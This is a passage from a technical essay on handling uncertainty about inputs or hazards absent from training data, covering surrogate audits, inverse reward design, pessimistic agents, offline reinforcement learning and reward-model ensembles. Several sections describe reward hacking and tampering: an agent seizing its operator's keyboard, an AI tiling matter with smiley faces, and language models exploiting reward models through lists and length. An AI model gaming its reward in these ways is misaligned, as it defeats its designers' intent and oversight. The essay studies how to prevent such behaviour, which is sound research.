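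These proofs use functions whose optimum depends on a hidden division of the inputs into groups. In a simplified example, 50 of 100 switches are useful. The output is the number of useful switches that are on, up to a maximum of 10, and the final design may have only ten switches on. If each recorded run set every switch on or off at random, a typical run had about 25 useful switches on, and there is a 99.7% chance that 1,000 runs all gave an output of exactly 10. A model that always predicts 10 fits those runs perfectly, but the engineer can't tell from them which switches are useful. Ten switches picked at random would give an output of about 5, half the optimum.

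Every column in this table varied, so the data pass the rank check. As with the reactor's temperature, many hypotheses have equal likelihood and lead to different decisions. But here a large enough random sample would include runs with fewer than ten useful switches on, whereas no number of runs at 80 °C reveals the effect of heating. A new log that included 90 °C would provide the missing evidence for the reactor, but in the problems that Balkanski and Singer constructed, no sampling distribution is good enough, and the optimizer has to choose its queries in response to earlier results. In the switch example, 100 tests with one switch on at a time would identify all the useful ones.

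### Certifying designs with true evaluations

In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) propose that designers may use a surrogate to suggest any design, but may count only true evaluations, such as experiments, as evidence that a design is good. This rule doesn't rely on the surrogate's error bars. They prove that conclusions reached this way are correct with a chosen probability, however wrong the surrogate is, although a bad surrogate can waste experiments.

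The guarantee fails if engineers add predictions to the dataset as though they were measurements. Ma and Zhao construct an example with two candidates in which a search that does this always certifies the worse one, without making a single true evaluation. In the reactor log, adding predicted yields at 90 °C would also make the temperature column vary, so the rank check would no longer flag it.

Good average accuracy doesn't make the rule unnecessary, because choosing the highest of many predictions favours designs with large positive errors. Ma and Zhao call the result a *selection tax*. If the errors have mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected overestimate at the best-looking of N candidates is at most

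2σ√(ln N)

With σ = 1, this limit is 4.3 for 100 candidates and 6.1 for 10,000. Ma and Zhao also give cases with independent Gaussian errors in which the overestimate grows at this rate, so after a wide search the chosen design can fall well short of its prediction even if the surrogate is unbiased. A wrong temperature slope causes a different kind of error. If the surrogate overestimates the slope by 0.2 per degree, it overestimates every design at 90 °C by 2, even if the engineer considers only one.

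True evaluations take a lot of resources, so Ma and Zhao also ask when a surrogate can replace some of them. They propose an audit that imitates deployment. The engineer repeatedly draws a pool of N candidates and evaluates only the one the surrogate ranks best. If about 300 such evaluations produce no failures, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the candidates selected this way fail. An audit of randomly chosen candidates would need a number of evaluations that grows in proportion to N, because selection can make rare errors more common among the chosen candidates.

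In one experiment, two surrogates from the same training recipe overpredicted 24.7% and 25.2% of randomly chosen candidates by more than the tolerance. When each was used to select a design from pools of 1,000 candidates, one never overpredicted the selected design by more than the tolerance, and the other always did. With 120 true evaluations and a nominal failure rate of 20%, an ordinary conformal lower bound also failed for up to 99% of the selected designs, while bounds from the deployment audit failed for at most 15%.

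Ma and Zhao measured the savings on a benchmark of 15,625 neural-network architectures whose accuracies were already known. To find designs in the top 1%, random search needed 25 times as many true evaluations as an audited surrogate that chose from pools of 100. When the 200 evaluations used to train the surrogate and the 120 used to audit it are included, the saving falls to 14-fold for a campaign that produced 100 designs and 6-fold for one that produced 25. The saving would probably be smaller against a search that learned from its own results.

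A surrogate that passes the audit gets what Ma and Zhao call a licence, which expires if the engineer retrains the surrogate or if the candidates or the objective change. These limits matter for an input that never varied in the training data, such as temperature. If every pool in the audit contains only designs at 80 °C, the licence doesn't cover a later search that includes 90 °C. If the pools include 90 °C and the surrogate ranks designs at that temperature highly, the engineer has to run the reactor at 90 °C to complete the audit.

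### Evaluating designs off the observed plane

The recorded designs lie on a plane in input space, where temperature is always 80 °C. Running a real test off that plane makes the temperature vary, so the result gives information about the effect of temperature as well as about the design tested. Suppose the temperature slope has a prior standard deviation of 0.2 per degree, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the engineer already knows the effect of flow. A single run at 90 °C reduces the epistemic standard deviation there from 2 to 0.89, and ten runs reduce it to 0.31. An optimizer that penalizes uncertainty can then use an error bar informed by measurements of the effect of heating.

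Testing only the designs the surrogate ranks highest may still leave some directions without variation. Suppose the catalyst dose was also constant, at 1 gram per litre, and the top-ranked designs all combine 90 °C with 2 grams per litre. If the yield falls by 1, the engineer can reject those designs but can't tell whether the heat or the catalyst lowered it. With independent priors on the two effects, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, even unlimited repeats would leave each effect estimated at −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.4. Runs at 90 °C and 1 gram per litre would separate the two effects.

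In a linear model, each new design can add variation in at most one new direction. A one-hot surrogate for the GB1 library would therefore need at least 988 new variants to learn the effect of every substitution at the 52 constant positions. Few laboratories would make that many, so most would still need a prior that connects the substitutions, such as one based on evolution or protein structure. They could use a smaller set of new variants to test whether that prior predicts the property they want.

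## Reward uncertainty in a robot that never saw lava

The engineers in the earlier examples knew what they wanted, such as a high yield or a bright protein, but were unsure which inputs would produce it. A robot's designer may not be able to say fully what she wants. She usually writes a *reward function*, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, and a planner searches for the behaviour with the highest score. If she forgets to mention a hazard, the score doesn't reflect it.

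*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She writes her reward function with maps of dirt and grass in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered, and a planner that optimizes her reward function as written may send the robot straight through the lava.

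### The designer's reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design* treats the formula Alice wrote, called the *proxy*, as evidence about the *true reward*, which represents what she really wants. The reward for a route is w·φ, where φ counts how often each feature (such as a cell of dirt) occurs on the route and w gives the weight of each feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training world, as judged by her true weights w:

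P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the routes that a robot using this proxy would take in the training world, and β represents Alice's skill. If β is 0, she writes a proxy at random. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the exponential over all the proxies she could have written.

If the training world contains no lava, the lava count is zero on every route, whatever the proxy. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w). If its prior is independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior, as with the reactor's temperature slope. Alice not mentioning lava is then no evidence that lava is harmless, because a weight of −100 would have produced the same behaviour on her maps as a weight of 0.

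Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other sums over routes instead, as if Alice had demonstrated β good routes in the training world.

### Planning for the worst case

A wide posterior for the lava weight makes no difference to a planner that maximizes expected reward, because only the average weight matters to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of weight vectors w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and score each cell by the lowest reward that any of them gives it:

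score of a route = sum over its cells of minᵢ (wᵢ·φ(cell))

Suppose that a straight route crosses five cells of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses ten cells of dirt. Each dirt cell has a known reward of −1, and the lava weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0. The expected reward is −5 for the straight route and −10 for the detour, so a planner that maximizes expected reward crosses the lava. Under the worst-case rule, the detour still scores −10, and the straight route has these average scores:

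| Prior standard deviation of the lava weight | Worst of 10 samples | Worst of 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.5 (cross) | −7.5 (cross) |
| 3 | −9.6 (cross) | −12.5 (detour) |
| 10 | −20.4 (detour) | −30.1 (detour) |

The number of samples plays the role of κ. The lowest of 10 samples is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is about 2.5 below. If the prior is wide enough, the robot avoids the lava even though nobody told it to.

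### The experiments in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated grids. The training world was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test worlds were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, under four conditions:

- *Side effects:* the robot has an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava.
- *Reward hacking:* two sensors agree about every training cell, but lava looks like a target to one and like grass to the other.
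- *Raw observations:* each cell gives 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain, and Alice fits a linear reward to examples of dirt, grass and target.
- *Classifier features:* Alice trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigns a reward to each label.

In the reward-hacking condition, the two sensors always agreed in training, so the difference between their readings never varied. The proxy therefore gives information about the sum of their weights for each terrain but not about how to divide it. Suppose a target cell is worth 1 in total and a grass cell −0.2. One sensor reads lava as target and the other reads it as grass. With equal, independent priors on the two sensors' weights, a lava cell has an average reward of 0.4 and a standard deviation equal to a single weight's prior standard deviation. A real target is worth 1 however the sum is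 divided, so the worst-case planner heads for a cell that both sensors identify as a target.

Inverse reward design reliably avoided both kinds of failure when given indicators for each terrain. It also kept the robot away from lava in the raw-observation condition, where Alice had built no lava detector and had forgotten that lava might exist. Many weight vectors that fit her proxy on the three familiar terrains give lava a low reward, and the planner avoids lava if its sample includes even one of them. This strongly supports the claim that an optimizer can use uncertainty to avoid a harm its designer didn't foresee.

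The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The classifier had no label for lava, so it labelled each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, with a fair chance of labelling at least one as a target. The literal proxy then rewarded the robot for going there. Inverse reward design also did worse, because it relied on the classifier's labels for its inference. If lava and dirt get the same label, as in feature collapse, no posterior over the label weights can separate them.

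### What the caution depends on

The prior has to include reward functions that penalize lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method is unlikely to work if the robot describes terrain by its red, green and blue values and the reward is linear in them. In their pictures, targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red, and pure yellow is the sum of pure red and pure green. If a yellow target is worth 1 and green grass is worth −0.2, a linear reward function without a constant term must give red lava 1.2, more than the target. Once the designer's proxy fixes the rewards for yellow and green, no uncertainty about red remains, so the robot drives into the lava even if it plans for the worst case.

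The planner also needs a zero point. Adding the same amount to every route's reward doesn't change which route has the highest expected reward, but it can change which has the best worst case if the amount varies between the sampled reward functions. Suppose a lava cell could be anything from 10 worse to 10 better than a dirt cell. If the planner sets dirt to 0, the worst case for lava is −10, so it chooses dirt. If it sets lava to 0 instead, the uncertainty about the difference is the same, but the worst case for dirt is now −10, so it chooses lava.

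Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three ways of fixing this reference point. The first always gives the starting position a reward of 0, so the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. The second gives a reward of 0 to the average features of good routes in the training world, so the robot tries to reproduce those features. The third measures each route against all the others available. The second worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test worlds. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They made this comparison on lava worlds before running the main experiment, so the good results aren't evidence that a designer could choose the reference point without examples of the hazard.

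Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same caution would make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold if gold had been missing from the training world. The proxy reward provides no evidence about the weight on lava or gold, so the two have the same worst case if their priors are the same.

Robots that learn from demonstrations have a similar problem. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, had a person steer a simulated robot along asphalt in an area without mud. They then tested three reward functions learned from the same demonstrations, with five runs per method in each test:

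| Method | Learned mud weight | Time in mud, test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.000 | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | −0.687 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian, Dirichlet prior | −1.253 | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Maximum likelihood left the mud weight at its starting value of zero, just as gradient descent left a network's weights on the reactor's temperature unchanged. Maximum likelihood also gave grass a weight of −0.304, so the robot preferred mud to grass. The Bayesian versions avoided mud completely in two tests, although their routes in the second test were over 60% longer.

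The robot seems to have avoided mud because the prior gave it a low average weight, although Ellis and colleagues attribute this avoidance to high uncertainty about mud. Their rule gives a terrain the lowest allowed weight only if the entropy of its weight reaches 99% of the maximum. Mud reached 98.1% with the uniform prior and 79.7% with the Dirichlet prior, so the program used the average weight in both cases. The allowed values were −2, −1, 0 and 1, which average −0.5, while the program learned a weight of 1 for asphalt from the demonstrations. Mud was therefore unattractive even without a penalty for uncertainty.

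### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove a guarantee for a much more general agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. What happens next in the agent's world may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the world may never return to an earlier state. The agent can ask a *mentor*, such as a person or a policy known to be safe, to choose an action for it.

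The agent has a prior over *world-models*, each a complete rule for how observations and rewards follow from past events and actions. At every step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined posterior probability exceeds a fixed share q. It then finds the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward among those models. If that worst case is zero, it defers to the mentor. Otherwise it defers with a probability that is higher when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

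Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. Let M be the true model of the world and M_E a copy of it in which every reward after E is zero. As long as E hasn't happened, M and M_E assign the same probability to everything the agent has observed, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays at its prior value. If M_E is among the models the agent keeps, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then either chooses a plan with a positive worst case or defers to the mentor.

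Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes E for the first time, over its whole lifetime, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − q) / P(M_E)

where P(M_E) is the prior probability of M_E. The mentor might still cause E. The proof relies on M and M_E having equal likelihood, the same fact that causes trouble for a surrogate in a never-varied direction.

The designer doesn't have to describe E or even be able to recognize it, but the prior must include both the true world and its copy M_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory, and by requiring that a program can detect E within slightly tighter limits. If P(M_E) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires q to be 0.99999999. A long period of decisions by the mentor can rule out other worlds, making both M and M_E more probable and lowering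 the required q.

Despite this caution, the agent can learn to outperform its mentor. In the limit, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. In one example, the mentor uses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long such learning takes, and no computer could run the agent with a rich set of models.

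Cohen and Hutter also apply the idea informally to an agent whose reward is a number that an operator types on a keyboard. The reward might depend on the operator's satisfaction or only on the number typed. While the operator types honest scores, both explanations fit equally well. Taking over the keyboard looks rewarding under the second explanation, but a pessimistic agent that keeps both would also consider how dissatisfied the operator would be. They don't claim to have settled this case. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, Cohen (2023) argues that pessimism based on well-quantified epistemic uncertainty is a viable path to safe artificial agents.

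### Exploits nobody thought of

A natural objection is that designers can't put a hazard into the prior if nobody has thought of it. The essay *Unforeseen maximum* describes an AI whose designers tell it to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy. The AI finds it can get far more smiles by turning all matter within reach into tiny smiley faces. The designers chose the goal because it favoured the best option they could think of, but the true maximum was an option they hadn't considered.

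Uncertainty about the reward doesn't necessarily help here. Suppose the prior contains only reward functions of the form w × (number of smiles), with w between 1 and 10. The agent is very uncertain about the value of a smile, but making smiley faces has the highest reward under every hypothesis, so even a pessimistic agent would make them.

*Unforeseen maximum* also discusses the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing sensory data, which he expected to lead to art and science. But the AI could score much higher with a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The essay adds that such options may not appear during development, when the AI can take fewer actions. A related essay, *Missing the weird alternative*, suggests that people systematically overlook strange options, so asking more designers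 to list hazards may not solve the problem.

A broad prior can cover a hazard without naming it. Alice had no lava indicator in the raw-observation condition, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem applies to events that nobody has described. A single event can also cover many exploits. Cohen and Hutter consider the event that the agent takes any action the mentor would never take. If a program can detect this event within the required limits, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take such an action. That would rule out turning matter into smiley faces, as long as the mentor would never do it, even if nobody had imagined it.

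This answers the objection that designers must list every exploit, but they must still choose a prior that gives the right models enough weight. The proof covers an event only while M_E has more than 1 − q of the posterior. At q = 0.99, fewer than 100 models can meet that condition at once. Raising q protects against more events, but it also makes the agent take more far-fetched dangers seriously, including imaginary dangers in useful things. If the prior is broad enough to include a penalty for every new thing, the agent has a reason to avoid the pot of gold as well as the lava.

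### Asking the designer

A designer can provide the missing evidence by answering a question about lava. In the route example, the robot could ask Alice whether she prefers the straight route or the detour. Suppose she reliably chooses by her true reward. If she picks the detour, the weight of the unfamiliar terrain is below −5. If she picks the straight route, the weight is above −5, and the straight route is better under every remaining hypothesis. The robot can therefore avoid lava and still cross gold, which it could not do with the worst-case rule alone.

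*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops a way to choose such questions. In its example, Alice wants a program to buy cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. We can infer from her finished reward only that the $7 flight is best.

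The program then offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would choose a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but her choice of the $8 flight reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. To select a question, the method estimates how much each possible set of reward functions would reduce its uncertainty about the true one:

expected information = H(answer) − average over true rewards of H(answer | true reward)

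H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, and the second discounts questions that Alice would answer inconsistently.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers on flights with 20 features and on a grid with 20 objects. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. Choosing questions for their expected information improved the decisions further.

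These questions worked because the training environment contained an overnight flight, even though the finished program never chose it. If every available flight had been in the daytime, Alice's answers could not have depended on her dislike of flying overnight, and the expected information about it would have been zero. In the same way, a robot can't learn Alice's view of lava by asking her about maps that contain only dirt and grass.

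*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses this by continuing to ask questions about environments the robot encounters after deployment. The method collects these environments in batches and gets an answer for each one. In one experiment, some features were zero in the early batches and began to vary in later ones. The robot reached near-optimal performance after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 when all the features varied from the start.

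That result may overstate how much the answers revealed about the new features. Each of the six batches provided ten answers, so the 40th answer came at the end of the fourth batch, before the last features had varied. A possible explanation is that the method chooses from a fixed set of candidate reward functions. If only one candidate matches the answers about familiar features, the posterior concentrates on it, along with whatever weights it gives the unfamiliar ones. In the simulation, these weights were correct because the true reward function was in the set, but a real designer's preferences may not match any candidate.

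Until it has enough answers, Liampas's robot uses a planner that penalizes uncertain rewards. While the robot was very uncertain, the penalty roughly halved the variance of its rewards, but the robot often stayed near its starting point instead of pursuing its goal. Liampas calls this *blindness to success* and warns that an extreme penalty could make the robot choose a harmful action because its result is certain. For example, a planner that subtracts 100 times the variance would choose a certain reward of −2 over an uncertain one with a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.1, which scores −7.

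Comparisons of short episodes can miss delayed harms. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an agent that infers a proxy from a designer's choices between pairs of partial histories, none longer than a fixed limit. If a harmful outcome always takes longer than that to appear, no history she compares includes it, so her choices provide no direct evidence about it, however many she makes.

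In both Mindermann's and Liampas's experiments, the answers came from programs that already had the true reward function. Liampas points out that real people don't have their preferences in this form and find it hard to judge a reward function from its weights, so he suggests showing them the routes it would produce. This would help Alice if she could see the lava on the route, but it would help less with a strange plan whose harm isn't visible in what the robot shows her.

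## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and in reward models for language models

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards, and can't try anything new before deployment. Alice's robot had to infer what she wanted from a formula she wrote before deployment, but this agent's data include the rewards themselves. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves that a pessimistic agent can have a performance guarantee even if the log covers the possible actions poorly.

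### The penalty in an unlogged direction

In their setting, each episode has H steps and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the total future reward of every action by regression, subtracts a penalty, and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty is

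β × √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

Here φ is a list of d numbers, called features, that describes a state and an action. The matrix Λ is the sum of the products φφᵀ over the logged episodes, plus λ times the identity matrix. The constants β and λ are positive.

Suppose that φ has length 1 and is at right angles to every logged feature vector. The logged products then contribute nothing when Λ multiplies φ, so Λφ = λφ and the penalty is

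β/√λ

This value depends only on the constants β and λ. For comparison, if n episodes had this feature vector and all the others were at right angles to it, the penalty would be β/√(n + λ). With λ = 1, 99 such episodes would reduce it to a tenth of β.

Jin and colleagues also give the penalty a Bayesian interpretation. With λ = 1, the regression is Bayesian, with independent standard Gaussian priors on the weights and a noise variance of 1. The agent therefore maximizes a lower confidence bound with κ = β, and the penalty in an unlogged direction is β times the prior standard deviation.

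The choice is even plainer in a method from *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021), which penalizes an action that occurs n times in the log by a constant divided by √n. For an action that never occurs, this formula would divide by zero, so the method uses the same penalty as for an action that occurs once.

### Why the guarantee still holds

The proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the agent's estimation error for every state and action, with high probability. Jin and colleagues get this from assumptions that limit how large the error can be, without needing evidence about the unlogged direction.

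They assume that the features are known, and that expected rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear in them. They also limit the size of the coefficients. Together with the limit on rewards, this means that the true weight along any direction is at most H√d. The regression sets the weight to zero in an unlogged direction, so its error there is at most H√d too. The theorem uses λ = 1 and

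β = c × d × H × √(log(2dHK/ξ))

where K is the number of episodes, ξ is the permitted probability of failure and c is a constant. If c is large enough, β exceeds H√d, and the penalty covers every effect that the assumptions allow.

The reactor can illustrate this as a problem with one step and two features, flow and temperature. Suppose that the reward is the flow feature plus an unknown weight times the temperature feature, which is 0 at 80 °C. The best flow at 80 °C gives a reward of 0.5. Heating to 90 °C permits a flow of 0.7 and raises the temperature feature to 0.5. The assumptions limit the temperature weight to between −1 and 1, so the true reward at 90 °C could be as low as 0.2. After a million runs at 80 °C, the uncertainty about flow is negligible and the results are:

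| β | Penalty at 90 °C | Lower bound at 90 °C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Heat to 90 °C |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Stay at 80 °C |
| 8.5 (the theorem's value with c = 1 and ξ = 0.05) | 4.3 | 0 (the lowest possible reward) | Stay at 80 °C |

All three agents have the same log. The first agent's β is too small for the theorem to apply, and its lower bound may be wrong by 0.4. The theorem's β grows slowly with the number of episodes, so extra runs at 80 °C make the agent that uses it slightly more cautious about heating. After only a thousand runs, that agent's penalty at 90 °C would be 3.4.

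This is a sound way to deal with a never-varied direction if the engineer knows a limit on the harm, which takes the place of evidence about it. Suppose the loss from an explosion would be 1,000 times the whole range of normal yields. To keep every reward between 0 and 1, she has to squeeze normal yields into about a thousandth of the scale. The agent then needs about a million times as many runs to detect a given difference in yield, because the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. If she leaves explosions out of the scale, a large β may still keep the reactor at 80 °C, but the theorem no longer applies.

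The features have to represent temperature, or the penalty will be the same at 90 °C as at 80 °C. The theorem also assumes the log comes from the same process the agent will face, so it doesn't cover a heater fault after deployment.

### How good the agent's policy is

Jin and colleagues prove that the agent's expected total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. Actions off that path don't affect the bound, however rarely they occur in the log. If the log covers the best path well, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The same argument works for any other policy, so the agent does nearly as well as any policy the log covers well.

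In the example, if the best setting is at 80 °C, the theorem's β limits the shortfall to about 0.03. If the best setting is at 90 °C, the limit is 8.5, which is useless because rewards only range from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on their bound in the worst case by more than a factor of β and a constant. The theorem therefore supports the claim that pessimism avoids bad unlogged actions but also misses good ones.

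Much of the penalty's benefit comes from actions that are rare in the log. Without a penalty, an agent may choose an action tried once with a lucky result over one with a thousand good results. Jin and colleagues call this *spurious correlation*, and the penalty removes it from their bound. For these rare actions, the data do help to set the penalty, because each further trial of an action reduces it.

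### Tuned penalties for learned simulators

Many practical agents use the log to train a simulator, a neural network that predicts the next state, and then practise inside it. They subtract a penalty from the reward where the simulator seems unreliable. In theory, the penalty should depend on how far the simulated dynamics are from the true ones. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can calculate this distance without knowing the true dynamics, so agents use substitutes such as the disagreement within an ensemble of simulators.

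Some substitutes work fairly well on simulated robots. For one running robot, the ensemble's standard deviation had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the simulator's error on data from other policies. The correlation was only 0.61 on paths chosen by policies that had exploited errors in the simulator. For a hopping robot, it was 0.79 in both tests. Lu and colleagues also found that successful penalties could assign high certainty to states far from the logged data. A simulator can be accurate in such states, so this need not be a mistake, but it means the penalty does not measure distance from the logged data.

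The theorem sets the penalty's weight, β, from limits on the rewards and coefficients, but practitioners usually tune it. *MOBODY* (2025) lists values of 1, 5 or 10. Lu and colleagues tuned the weight and other settings by Bayesian optimization, and got much better results with settings very different from those in use. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), a weight of 1.0 gave a four-legged robot a good policy, while a badly chosen weight produced an overconfident policy that failed on the real dynamics. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated the set-up with a different simulator. Without a penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states.

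*Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) proposes that engineers also use a limited number of real trials to choose between simulators. As with Ma and Zhao's audits, the results apply only to the conditions included in the trials, such as the load the robot carries.

### Properties that comparisons never varied

Developers of language models often train them with human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, uses the standard assumption about how scores relate to choices:

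P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Only the difference between the scores matters. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the likelihood depends only on the difference between the two answers' features, as *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) sets out. A property can therefore vary across the dataset and still provide no evidence, if it never differs within a pair.

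For example, suppose half the prompts are in French and half in English, and every answer is in the language of its prompt. A column for language would vary from row to row, but the difference within each pair would always be zero. The comparisons would contain no evidence about how people would rate a French answer to an English prompt. The same is true of made-up references if no answer contains any, and of polite openings if every answer has one. A developer can find such gaps by applying the rank check to the differences between paired answers, but only for properties that the features represent.

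Comparisons also leave the overall level of the scores undetermined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the likelihood. Two ensemble members can therefore agree about every comparison and still give very different scores, so the lowest score is meaningless unless the members share a zero point, which Alice's robot also needed.

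Eisenstein and colleagues fix the level of the scores by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. The penalty is necessary for an ensemble, but in the language example it also centres the scores of French pairs and of English pairs on the same value. Every member can then learn to score the two languages as equally good on average, so the members would agree about a comparison that no person ever made.

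### Ensembles against overoptimization

If developers optimize a language model against a reward model for long enough, the reward model's scores may keep rising while people's opinion of the answers falls. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pessimism prevents it. The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

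They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic. One optimizer was *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization, but the mean did when labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final result over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

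The other optimizer was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization here but didn't eliminate it. Coste and colleagues had to add a small *KL penalty*, which lowers the model's reward when it gives its answers a higher probability than the initial model gave them. A weight of 0.01 was enough with a pessimistic ensemble, but a single reward model required 0.2, which noticeably worsened the results. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later found that a model with three output heads, which takes less compute, also reduced overoptimization.

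Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained language models. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-back comparisons, but they often disagreed about optimized answers. For the largest size they ensembled, the summaries chosen by best-of-n beat the initial model's summaries at these rates, as judged by a still larger reward model:

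| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretrained model | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretrained models | 90% |

Ensembles helped, but some exploits remained. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons. In another task, summaries doubled in length. In a third, where training rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so the exploits could not be detected from disagreement between members.

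### Rare properties and missing properties

These experiments mostly concern sparse or noisy data. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests, the candidates came from the same kind of model that had written the training answers. If that model produces a made-up reference once in a million answers, the chance of finding one among 12,500 candidates for a prompt is about 1%. The search therefore mostly finds unusual examples of the kinds of answers already in the training data. The larger gains with noisy labels also suggest that the ensemble was averaging out and penalizing errors from limited data.

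Reinforcement learning can go further, because it can make a rare property common. Taking a property from one in a million answers to every answer adds about 13.8 units of KL divergence. If the KL penalty has a weight of 0.01, this lowers the reward by only 0.14 points, so training will favour the property if the reward model overrates it by more than that. At a weight of 0.2, the penalty is 2.8 points. This protection doesn't depend on the reward model's error bars, but the developer again has to choose its strength.

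The failures that Eisenstein and colleagues found concern properties that did vary in the training data. About 8% of answers in the helpfulness data were lists. If the two answers in each pair were independent, about 15% of pairs contained exactly one list, or over 3,000 of the roughly 22,000 comparisons in the training half. The reward models were trained on this evidence and still scored lists too highly. This is a separate problem for the opposing claim, and perhaps a worse one, because it shows that an ensemble can be confidently wrong even about a property that varied. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves answers to regions where all the ensemble's members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

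Neither group ran the more direct experiment of removing every comparison in which either answer contains a list, retraining the ensemble, and measuring its disagreement about lists. The result would depend partly on the members' starting weights, as in the reactor's ensembles, and partly on pretraining. A language model that has read many complaints about fake references may already represent them as bad, much as a protein model can carry evidence about an unmutated position. Ensembles with different pretraining have an advantage, so pretraining affects how reward models judge optimized answers, but those judgments may still be wrong about a property that no rater compared.

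### Tests and proposals from 2025 and 2026

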